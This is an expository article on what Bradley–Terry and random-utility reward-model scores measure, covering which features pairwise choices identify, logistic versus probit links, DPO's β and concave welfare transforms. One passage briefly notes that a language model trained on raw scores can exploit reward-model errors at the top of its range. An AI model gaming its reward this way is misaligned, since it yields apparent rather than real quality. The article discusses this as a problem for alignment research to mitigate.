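# What Bradley–Terry and Random-Utility Reward Scores Measure, and What a Concave Transform of Them Means

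## What is a reward-model score, and why apply a concave transform to it?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers build reward models because nobody can write down in advance what makes a chatbot's answer good, but most people can compare two answers and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, uses these picks to improve a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

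Some researchers apply a concave function to the scores before averaging or adding them. The function's output rises less with each further unit of score, so improving a poor response counts for more than improving a good one by the same amount. Economists and philosophers apply concave functions to measures of people's well-being to favour the worse off. Whether this makes sense for reward models depends on what their scores measure.

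### One choice between two responses

An annotator, a person who judges responses for the developer, sees a prompt and two responses, a and b, and marks the better one. Over many such judgments a wins some share p of the time. The usual statistical model gives each response a score r and assumes that p depends only on the difference between the two scores:

p = F(r(a) − r(b))

Here F is the link function, an increasing function that turns a score difference into a choice probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition F(t) = 1 − F(−t). This condition guarantees that if a beats b 70% of the time, b beats a the other 30%, and that equal scores give even odds.

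Nearly all reward models use the Bradley–Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Zermelo gave each competitor a positive number, its playing strength w, and set the chance of winning to that competitor's share of the combined strength:

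p = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b))

The score is the logarithm of the strength, so w = exp(r). Substituting this and dividing through by w(a) gives the form that appears in work on language models:

p = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The Bradley–Terry link σ is the logistic function. The odds that a beats b, p / (1 − p), equal w(a) / w(b), which is exp(r(a) − r(b)), so a score difference is the logarithm of the odds, or logit. A difference of 1.1 gives odds of about three to one, a win rate of about 75%. A difference of 2.2 gives about nine to one, or 90%, and a difference of 4.4 gives about 81 to one, or 98.8%. The first 2.2 points of score difference therefore raise the win rate by about 40 percentage points, from 50%, and the next 2.2 raise it by fewer than nine.

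No annotator ever writes down a score. Developers take a language model, fit it with a small final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust its weights to make this loss small on average over the recorded comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If a scores 2.2 higher than b, the loss is about 0.1 when a person picks a and about 2.3 when a person picks b. If people pick a in 90 of 100 comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the difference is the natural logarithm of 9, which is about 2.2. A larger difference would slightly reduce the loss on the 90 comparisons where people picked a, but the total loss on the other 10 would rise by more. Fitting the model therefore means choosing the scores that best predict which response people pick.

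The prediction can fail because ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own win rate, and the model has only nine free numbers to match them. Fang and colleagues note that no scores can reproduce a rock–paper–scissors cycle, in which a tends to beat b, b tends to beat c, and c tends to beat a.

### Random-utility models

Random-utility models use noise to explain why someone who scores a above b sometimes chooses b. Each option has a fixed score plus a random term, written r(a) + ε(a), and the person chooses the option with the higher total. They therefore choose a when the noise difference ε(b) − ε(a) is less than r(a) − r(b). The link function F is the cumulative distribution function of that noise difference. If each random term follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, the difference follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry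 model. If the terms are normal, we get the model Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The spread of the noise also sets the unit of the scores. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the noise difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a score difference of 2.2 is about 1.2 standard deviations.

*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, contrasts two interpretations of the noise. In the psychological interpretation, a person's choice is itself random, so the same person may choose differently tomorrow. McFadden, who developed the economic version to study decisions such as whether to commute by car or bus, treated each person's choice as fully determined and used randomness to represent tastes and circumstances that the analyst cannot see. Reward-model data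 usually pool many annotators, so a 90% win rate could arise because each annotator picks the less popular response one time in ten, or because one in ten annotators consistently prefers it.

### Training a language model on the scores

Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model to raise its expected score. Left unchecked, this training would push the model towards whatever strange text happens to score highest, so the objective includes a penalty for departing from the starting model. In the notation of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, training maximises

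E[r(x, y)] − γ KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the trained model π, and π₀ is the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over responses from the trained model, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number γ sets the weight of the penalty.

The exact solution to this problem is a model that gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / γ). If one response scores 2.2 above another, the ratio of their probabilities grows from its starting value by a factor of about nine when γ = 1, and about 81 when γ = 0.5. Two reward models that rank every response identically can therefore produce quite different chatbots, because the sizes of the score differences also affect how the trained model behaves.

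Wang and colleagues object to the raw scores for this reason. They consider two candidate responses that beat an already good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. The candidates' Bradley–Terry scores differ by about 2.3, so training with γ = 1 multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by ten, although a human would consider them about equally good and the reward model probably cannot tell them apart reliably. Wang and colleagues instead subtract the reference response's score and apply log σ, a concave function that is close to a straight line well below the reference and nearly flat well above it. This reduces the factor from ten to 1.01. Training then focuses on prompts where the responses are still poor, and the language model gains less from exploiting errors at the top of the reward model's range.

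### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Numbers can carry more or less information about the things they label. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types according to which changes to the numbers preserve that information. The simplest type only names things, like the numbers on football shirts.

An ordinal scale records only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, don't show whether the winner beat the runner-up by a hundredth of a second or a full minute. Any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original, so averaging the labels is risky. A runner who came first and third in two races has the same average place as one who came second twice, but changing the label for third place to 10 breaks the tie, even though the race results are the same.

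On an interval scale, the sizes of differences are meaningful too. The steps from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius and from 20 to 30 are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. The zero is a convention, so ratios of readings are not meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard warning that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit the same two readings are 140 and 86, and the first is no longer double the second. An interval scale allows any transformation of the form ax + b with a positive, where a changes the unit and b changes the zero.

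A ratio scale has a true zero, so we can choose only the unit. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, whether we measure them in metres or inches. Temperature in kelvins is also on a ratio scale.

A scale is cardinal if the relative sizes of differences on it carry information, as they do on interval and ratio scales. Taking an average requires at least an interval scale, but some operations require more. Stevens wrote of ratio scales that "only with these scales may we properly indulge in logarithmic transformations", and the logarithm is a concave function.

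### Concave functions and the worse off

A function g is concave if its value at a point between two others is never below the straight line that joins them:

g(ta + (1 − t)b) ≥ t g(a) + (1 − t) g(b), for every t between 0 and 1

A function is strictly concave if the inequality is strict whenever a and b differ and t lies strictly between 0 and 1. For an increasing function, this means that each further unit of input adds less to the output than the one before. The square root, for example, rises by 1 between 0 and 1, by about 0.41 between 1 and 2, and by about 0.32 between 2 and 3.

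In welfare economics, the utilitarian sum adds people's levels of well-being, v₁ + … + vₙ. The prioritarian sum first transforms each level, giving g(v₁) + … + g(vₙ), where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings*, trace the utilitarian idea to Jeremy Bentham and the prioritarian one to the philosopher Derek Parfit, and use both to ask how much a reduction in the risk of death is worth at different ages. Their model has two layers of concavity, which are easy to confuse. First, extra income adds less to well-being the richer a person is, which the well-being numbers already reflect. Second, g makes an equal gain in well-being count for more when it goes to someone worse off.

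One candidate for g is the square root, which *Double Threshold Prioritarianism* mentions in a discussion of health-care priorities. It belongs to one of the two families of transforms that economists use most. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2024) describes both.

The power form, also known as the Atkinson or Kolm–Atkinson form, is

g(v) = v^(1−η) / (1 − η), or log v when η = 1

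The exponential or Kolm–Pollak form is

g(v) = −exp(−αv)

The parameters η and α are both coefficients of inequality aversion, and larger values favour the worse off more strongly. Under the power form, a small gain at level v has weight v^(−η), so a person at half someone else's level gets 2^η times the weight, whatever the two levels are. With η = 3, it would be worth taking up to eight dollars from one person to give one dollar to another who is half as rich, provided the amounts are small. People endorse roughly this value of η in surveys on income; Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite an average of 2.9 among a sample of students and 3.27 among residents of Ontario. Under the exponential form, a person d units below someone else gets exp(αd) times the weight, whatever the two levels are.

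Suppose one policy leaves two people with well-being of 1 and 9, and another leaves them with 4 and 5. A higher total is better in every row.

| Sum | Policy 1: (1, 9) | Policy 2: (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 10 | 9 |
| Power form, η = 0.5 | 8.00 | 8.47 |
| Exponential form, α = 0.5 | −0.62 | −0.22 |

The first policy has the higher utilitarian sum, but the second ranks higher on both prioritarian sums because it raises the worse-off person from 1 to 4 while lowering total well-being by only one unit. This ranking depends on the strength of the aversion. With α = 0.01, the exponential function is almost a straight line over this range, and the first policy ranks higher again.

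### The missing zero

The example works because it treats the numbers as measurements of how well off people are. Fleurbaey and Zambrano say their analysis applies to any index of advantage that is cardinally measurable and comparable between people. Income comes close to meeting this condition, because everyone understands its zero and its unit is the same for all. The power form needs that zero, since "half as well off" means nothing without one. It also generally can't be used with negative values, a problem that *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* raises for the inequality index built on it, and Bradley–Terry scores are often negative.

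The zero point of reward scores is also arbitrary. Wang and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. That amount cancels out of the training objective if the scores are used raw, but not after a concave transform, which gives equal score differences different weights depending on their level. A difference of 1 always corresponds to a predicted win rate of 73%, but under the square root the step from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 and the step from 101 to 102 adds 0.05. The spacing of the scores is also uncertain because it depends on an assumption about noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that two-way choices reveal a reward gap only after division by the noise scale. A different link function would also stretch some gaps more than others. The result of a concave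 transform therefore depends on a zero and a spacing that the choice data may not determine.

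## Which features of the scores do pairwise choices determine?

The Bradley–Terry model uses only score differences, so scores of 3 and 1 give the first response a win rate of 88%, as do scores of 103 and 101. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every strength by exp(c), which doesn't change each response's share of a pair's combined strength, so c can't be determined from any number of comparisons.

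Pairwise choices don't determine the zero point of the scores, so statisticians choose it by convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) compares the two usual conventions, setting one item's score to zero and making all the scores sum to zero. Both give the same score differences, but they distribute the uncertainty differently. Making the scores sum to zero gives the smallest total variance. When one item's score is set to zero, that item appears to have no uncertainty, and if it took part in only a few comparisons, the uncertainty about it spreads to all the other scores. The same problem arises when researchers measure scores against a reference response, because any error in that response's score affects every result.

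### A separate zero for every prompt

In a reward model, the constant can differ for every prompt x, because annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

Suppose the best answer to a maths question scores 6 and the best poem written for another prompt scores 2. We can't conclude from this that the maths answer is better, because the scores would fit the comparisons equally well if we subtracted 4 from the score of every answer to the maths question.

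A trained network does output particular numbers, but the loss gives no reason to prefer its values of C(x) to any others. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes a practical consequence for ensembles, which are groups of reward models whose scores developers combine. A cautious developer might use the lowest score in the group, so that one model's mistaken enthusiasm does no harm. But if one model happens to score all responses to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, the lowest score will nearly always be that model's, and the rest of the group will have no influence. The remedy in *Helping or Herding?* is to add a small penalty to the loss:

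η (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

This pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero, so zero falls about midway between the scores of the responses that the annotator compared. Scores from different reward models become comparable. Scores for different prompts do not, because two excellent responses to one prompt and two terrible responses to another would both have scores centred on zero.

### Connected comparisons

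Even within one prompt, pairwise choices determine the score differences between all responses only if a chain of comparisons connects every response to every other. If annotators compare a with b, and c with d, but never compare a or b with c or d, we can add 10 to the scores of c and d without changing any prediction about the comparisons they made. If they also compare b with c, we can no longer do this, because the difference between the scores of a and d is then the sum of three differences that we can estimate from the data. Fang and colleagues describe linking all the responses in this way as a necessary condition for a global ranking.

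The estimated scores are finite only if, however we divide the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. Wu and colleagues use this condition, which Lester Ford Jr. published in 1957. A connected drawing of the comparisons is not enough, because one group may have won every comparison with the other. Moving the two groups' scores further apart would then always improve the fit, so no finite gap would be best.

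If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the comparisons for different prompts are disconnected, and each prompt's scores have a separate zero. Annotators could connect them by judging, for example, whether a poem answers its prompt better than a proof answers a different one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for such comparisons and find no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt.

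### Scores in units of noise

The choices also leave the unit of the scores open. If the noise scale s appears explicitly, the model is

p = F((r(a) − r(b)) / s)

Pairwise choices determine only the ratio of the score difference to the noise scale s. A score difference of 2 with a noise scale of 1 and a difference of 4 with a noise scale of 2 both give a choice probability of F(2), which is 88% under the logistic function. Writing the model as σ(r(a) − r(b)) sets s to 1, so scores are measured in units of noise. A score difference of 2 could therefore come from careless annotators comparing responses of very different quality or from careful annotators comparing responses of similar quality.

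Even this ratio is meaningful only if all pairs share one noise scale. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if the noise scale can differ between pairs, any scores that rank the more popular response higher in every compared pair can fit the choices exactly. The choices then determine only the order of the scores. Suppose a beats b 73% of the time, b beats c 73% of the time, and a beats c 88% of the time. These rates correspond to log-odds of 1, 1 and 2. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit them if the noise scale is 1 for every pair. Scores of 10, 1 and 0 fit them equally well if the noise scale is 9 for a and b, 1 for b and c, and 5 for a and c.

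### The unit in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best model under a divergence penalty of weight γ, whose probabilities are proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / γ). Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = γ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + C(x)

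Any language model π therefore implies a set of scores, up to a constant for each prompt. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The implied score difference is γΔ, and dividing it by the noise scale gives

p = σ(γΔ / s) = σ(βΔ), where β = γ / s

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that the comparisons identify only β, the ratio of the penalty weight to the noise scale. A penalty weight of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 gives the same loss as a penalty weight of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2. A small β could therefore reflect a weak penalty or noisy annotators, although developers usually think of β as the strength of the penalty. Separating the two requires choosing a unit for the scores.

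The setting of β also affects how far training gets. The slope of the loss −log σ(βΔ) with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), so a small β makes every update small. Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the size of this slope falls below some tolerance τ. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives the margin that the model reaches:

Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1), for β > 2τ

If β is below 2τ, the model barely moves from its starting point. The margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks beyond that. Kruzhilov observed this pattern when training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a public set of comparisons. The model hardly changed at very small values of β. Its final divergence from the starting model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. If β acted only as a penalty weight, the model should have moved furthest at the smallest values.

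Two runs on another public dataset, UltraFeedback, show that the fit to the comparisons reveals little about the unit. One used β = 0.01, and the other β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. Their losses on held-out comparisons were nearly identical, but their divergences from the starting model differed by a factor of about three. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where another language model judges the answers, differed by about 14 percentage points. The loss depends only on the product βΔ, and the two runs reached similar products with different margins.

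### One comparison per pair

If we knew the exact win rate of every pair, the Bradley–Terry model would at least fix the size of each difference between scores in units of noise. But developers rarely collect enough judgments to estimate a win rate. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. One analysis of its data covered 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward-model data, each response typically appears in just one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

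Suppose one annotator prefers a to b, and nothing else constrains the two scores. The loss is −log σ(d), where d is a's score minus b's, and it keeps falling as d grows. The same is true of a hundred unanimous judgments, because there is still no disagreement to limit d. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023), a theoretical study of how people choose, calls utility differences immaterial when every choice is deterministic.

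The size of the difference must then come from somewhere else. It could come from regularisation, which penalises large values with a term such as kd², or from early stopping, which we can represent with Kruzhilov's tolerance and β = 1. The table shows the score difference that each would produce from a single choice of a over b.

| What limits the difference | Setting | Score difference | Predicted win rate of a |
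|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty kd² | k = 0.1 | 1.18 | 76% |
| Penalty kd² | k = 0.01 | 2.82 | 94% |
| Early stopping | τ = 0.1 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Early stopping | τ = 0.01 | 4.60 | 99% |

All four settings rank a above b, but the largest difference is nearly four times the smallest. The penalty in *Helping or Herding?* acts on the sum of the two scores, so it fixes their midpoint but does not stop the difference from growing.

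Generalisation also affects the size of score differences. A reward model computes scores from the text, so it can't set each score independently. Suppose the data include 100 pairs of similar responses in which only one response cites a source, and annotators prefer the response with the citation in 80 of them. A network that treats these pairs as alike will learn to score the response with the citation about 1.4 points higher, the natural logarithm of 80/20. Each pair has only one label, but disagreement across similar pairs limits the difference in the same way as disagreement across repeated judgments of one pair.

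Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that the true scores vary smoothly with the network's numerical representation of the text, that training gets close to the best possible fit, and that the link function is logistic. With limited data, the sizes of the score differences still depend on which texts the network treats as similar.

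Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to identify the good ones. A correct ranking is enough when a developer generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, but training with a divergence penalty and averaging transformed scores both depend on the sizes of the differences between scores.

### Debreu's theorem

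If the set of options is rich enough, the order of the choice probabilities can determine the spacing of the scores as well as their ranking, without assuming a particular link function. Gérard Debreu proved this in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958).

Let P(a, b) be the probability that a person chooses a over b. The theorem concerns utilities u, which play the role of scores, such that

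P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

This formula doesn't specify a link function. It says only that a larger utility difference goes with a higher choice probability. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, gives two conditions that together guarantee that such utilities exist:

- **The quadruple condition:** P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).
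- **Solvability:** if a beats b with probability at least q, and beats c with probability at most q, then there is some option e that a beats with probability exactly q.

If the utilities exist, the quadruple condition must hold, because rearranging u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Without solvability, the condition does not guarantee that the utilities exist. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in their account of Debreu's result in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, also require P(a, c) to vary continuously with P(a, b) and P(b, c). They report that the utilities are then unique up to a linear transformation, so only the zero and the unit can be chosen freely.

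An order can determine spacing. Suppose a response a₁ beats a response a₀ 60% of the time, a₂ beats a₁ 60% of the time, and so on. Equal probabilities imply equal utility differences, so these responses are evenly spaced in utility. We can measure a larger difference by counting steps, and measure more finely by using 51% instead of 60%. Replacing u by its square root would make the higher steps shorter than the lower ones, although the choice probability is the same for each, so the square root can't satisfy Debreu's formula. We can also use the steps to find the link function F, because the win rate of a₂ over a₀ is the value of F at a difference of two steps.

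Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, obtains a similar result for language models. He assumes that all prompts share one link function but leaves the function unknown. If two sets of scores fit the choices equally well, some increasing function m must convert the score differences in one set into those in the other. Consider three responses to the same prompt, and let d₁ be the difference between the first and second and d₂ the difference between the second and third. The difference between the first and third is d₁ + d₂, so

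m(d₁ + d₂) = m(d₁) + m(d₂)

If the comparisons cover enough such triples, the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation multiply every difference by a constant. The choices then determine the scores except for one unit shared by all prompts and a separate zero for each prompt. In his training objective, Kallus also fixes the total divergence from the starting model instead of setting a penalty weight, so changing the unit, for example by multiplying all the scores by 10, doesn't change which model is best.

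### Why finite data leave the spacing open

Debreu's theorem requires a response for every intermediate choice probability, and no finite set of responses can provide that. Ryan gives lotteries as an example of a rich enough set, since their chances of winning can vary continuously. Annotators see only a few of the enormous number of possible chatbot responses to each prompt. The theorem also treats choice probabilities as known, but one label can't distinguish a 60% win rate from a 70% one.

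Davidson and Marschak's analysis of three options shows how much freedom remains. Suppose that

P(a, c) ≥ P(a, b) ≥ P(b, c) ≥ 1/2

and set u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0 to fix the unit and the zero. The inequalities then say only that b is at least as close to c as it is to a, so u(b) can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a precise answer of 0.27, but the precision comes from the logistic function. The range narrows as we add options, because n options have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare and only n utilities to determine. The spacing of the scores thus depends partly on the data and partly on the assumed link function, and the data contribute more when the comparisons are dense.

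When one option always beats another, choices between them also don't determine how far apart their utilities are. Davidson and Marschak consider a person who always chooses six cents over five cents and $5,000 over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so Debreu's formula would make the two utility differences equal, which they call "intuitively absurd". They therefore exclude probabilities of 0 and 1 from their theory. Reward-model data probably contain many pairs in which one response would always win, such as a sensible answer paired with a string of gibberish. Measuring the gap between two such responses would require a chain of intermediate responses, each of which sometimes loses to the one below it.

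The quadruple condition may also be false for the people who make the choices. It implies that if a beats b and b beats c more often than not, then a beats c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives a counterexample in which a beats both b and c 52.5% of the time, while b beats c 62% of the time. No scores can reproduce these rates with any increasing link function. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives a score of about 0.27 to a, 0.33 to b and 0 to c, so b scores highest although a beats it more often than not. When the model fails in this way, the fitted scores also depend on how often annotators compare each pair.

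### Differences and ratios

Even ideal data don't determine whether to write the model in terms of scores or strengths, which are the exponentials of scores, because differences of scores and ratios of strengths predict the same choices. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced, but the corresponding strengths are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second step is 2.7 times as large as the first.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call a utility function absolutely cardinal if the evidence leaves only its zero and unit free, and relatively cardinal if this is true only once we have chosen a form for the model. Debreu's theorem gives relatively cardinal utilities because it specifies that choices depend on utility differences. Taking exponentials of these utilities gives another utility function that represents the same choices with ratios instead of differences. Baccelli and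 Mongin think a relatively cardinal utility function can still represent strength of preference, but they doubt that choice frequencies can establish that it does.

Whether we average strengths or scores can change which of two language models looks better. Suppose that on some prompt, one model gives a response of strength 1 half the time and strength 9 the other half, while another always gives a response of strength 4. The first model has the higher average strength (5 against 4), but the second has the higher average score (1.39 against 1.10). Scores are the logarithms of strengths, so averaging raw scores already means averaging a concave transform of the strengths.

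## How do logistic, probit and other noise assumptions change the scores?

Choosing a link function means choosing a distribution for the noise in people's choices. Gumbel noise gives the logistic link, and normal noise gives the probit link. The two links predict almost the same choices between closely matched responses, but they give noticeably different scores when one response nearly always wins.

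### The logistic link from Gumbel noise

The Gumbel distribution has the cumulative distribution function exp(−exp(−x)). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof that Gumbel noise leads to the Bradley–Terry model. He credits the result to Holman and Marley. The proof turns the noise into waiting times.

Let Y be a random waiting time that exceeds t with probability exp(−t). Then −log Y has the Gumbel distribution, because −log Y is at most x exactly when Y is at least exp(−x), which happens with probability exp(−exp(−x)). A person with Gumbel noise therefore chooses a over b when

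r(a) − log Y(a) > r(b) − log Y(b)

Taking exponentials of both sides and rearranging gives

Y(a) / w(a) < Y(b) / w(b)

where w = exp(r) is the strength. Dividing a waiting time by w makes the event arrive w times as fast, so the choice works like a race between two random events, and the person picks the option whose event happens first. To find the chance that a wins, we add up, over all times t, the chance that a's event happens at t while b's has not yet happened:

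p = ∫₀^∞ w(a) exp(−w(a)t) exp(−w(b)t) dt = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b))

This is Zermelo's formula. If a has strength 3 and b has strength 1, a's event comes first 75% of the time.

### The probit link from normal noise

Normal noise needs less work, because the difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. If each option's noise has standard deviation σ, the difference has standard deviation σ√2, and

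p = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The inverse of Φ, called the probit, converts a win rate back into a score difference.

Probit scores are reported in two units that differ by a factor of √2. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) uses the standard deviation of one option's noise, so its Case V formula multiplies the probit by √2. Cattelan's *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) uses the standard deviation of the difference between the two options' noise, which gives p = Φ(r(a) − r(b)). A 90% win rate corresponds to a score difference of 1.81 in Thurstone's unit and 1.28 in Cattelan's. The choice of unit doesn't change the relative sizes of score differences.

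Correlated noise also changes only the unit of the scores if the correlation ρ is the same for every pair. Thurstone gives the example of someone who judges two handwriting samples in a generous mood and sees more merit in both. The shared part of the noise cancels when the person compares them, and the standard deviation of the difference becomes σ√(2 − 2ρ). Yellott proves that no set of choices is enough to determine ρ.

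Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the spacing of the options that makes the noise normal, and wrote: "This involves no assumption of a normal distribution or of anything else." This is correct for one option, since we can always stretch or compress a scale until the noise around one point is normal. But the same stretching has to make the noise normal around every other option too, and it may not. Thurstone recognised that this made his definition testable, and suggested trying triangular and other distributions to see whether they fit people's judgments better. He limited the definition to repeated judgments by one person. For judgments pooled from a group, he called normality an assumption, safe only if the group is not split by prejudices about particular features of the samples.

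### Score differences under each link

The table shows the score difference that each link assigns to a given win rate. The probit column uses Cattelan's unit. The table also includes two other distributions for the noise difference, the sharply peaked Laplace and the Cauchy, which often produces extreme values.

| Win rate | Logistic | Probit | Logistic ÷ probit | Laplace | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
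| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.7 | 1.61 | 3.08 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 2.0 | 3.91 | 31.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.2 | 6.21 | 318 |

The ratio of logistic to probit values in the table stays near 1.6 up to a win rate of about 75% and then climbs to 2.2, so the two scales differ by more than their unit. The ratio climbs because large values are rarer under normal noise. Moving from 99% to 99.9% makes an upset ten times rarer, which takes another 2.3 points on the logistic scale but only 0.76 on the probit scale.

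These are the two win rates in Wang and colleagues' example, where training on logistic scores with γ = 1 favours the second candidate by a factor of ten. If we instead use probit scores, multiplied by 1.6 to match the logistic ones near even odds, the candidates' scores differ by about 1.2, and training multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about 3.4. Switching to a probit link does part of what Wang and colleagues wanted from their concave transform, but it can also change welfare rankings.

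Mistaken labels also affect the scores differently under the two links. Suppose a reward model predicts that response a has a 99.9% chance of beating response b, and an annotator then picks b. The loss is 6.9 under either link, but the slope of the loss determines how strongly this label pulls the two scores together. That slope is about 1 under the logistic link and 2.1 under the probit link in the matched units. The logistic slope never exceeds 1, while the probit slope keeps growing with the score difference. A few careless labels can therefore compress probit scores more than logistic ones.

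### A test with three options

Debreu's theorem implies that sufficiently rich choice data would determine the link. Three options are enough for a simple test. If we know how often a beats b and how often b beats c, each link predicts how often a beats c:

p(a, c) = F(F⁻¹(p(a, b)) + F⁻¹(p(b, c)))

To predict how often a beats c, the formula converts the win rates of a over b and b over c into score differences, adds them, and converts the sum back into a win rate. Under the logistic link, this amounts to multiplying odds. If a beats b 90% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 in each case, so the predicted odds that a beats c are 81 to 1, or 98.8%. Under the probit link, a 90% win rate corresponds to a score difference of 1.28, so the sum is 2.56 and the predicted win rate is 99.5%.

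| Link | Both win rates 60% | Both 75% | Both 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 69.4% | 91.1% | 99.5% |
| Logistic | 69.2% | 90.0% | 98.8% |
| Laplace | 68.0% | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Cauchy | 68.3% | 85.2% | 94.9% |

Suppose we know exactly how often a beats b and b beats c, and accept a 5% chance of choosing the wrong link whichever is correct. If both win rates are 90%, we need about 1,800 comparisons of a and c to tell the probit and logistic links apart. In those comparisons, a would lose about 9 times under the probit link and 22 times under the logistic link. With win rates of 75% we need about 7,200 comparisons, and with 60% about a million. If we also have to estimate the two 90% win rates, we need roughly 2,300 comparisons of each of the three pairs, or nearly 7,000 in total. Reward-model datasets often contain only one judgment per pair.

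Extreme win rates give the most statistical information about the link but are also the most sensitive to slips. Suppose the probit link is correct, but annotators click the wrong button 1% of the time. If the recorded win rates for the first two pairs are 90%, the recorded rate for a against c would be about 98.6%, slightly below the logistic prediction of 98.8%. A researcher who ignored the slips would wrongly choose the logistic link.

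### Telling the models apart in real data

*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) constructs a family of models that connects Bradley–Terry to Thurstone. The models extend the race between waiting times to a competition for points. Each option scores points at random times, at an average rate equal to its strength, and the first to reach r points wins. The time taken to reach r points follows a gamma distribution. When r = 1, the first point decides the winner, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. As r grows, each option's total time is a sum of more random waiting times, so its distribution approaches a normal one and the model approaches Thurstone's. In the three-option test with win rates of 90%, a race to two points predicts that a beats c 99.1% of the time, between the logistic model's 98.8% and the probit model's 99.5%.

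Hamilton, Tawn and Firth report in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) that fitted logistic and probit models are usually very similar in practice, citing Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) among other works. Even a Laplace link can be hard to rule out. Yellott describes a large set of comparisons, published by the biologist Richard Dawkins in 1969, that the Laplace, logistic and probit models all fitted very well.

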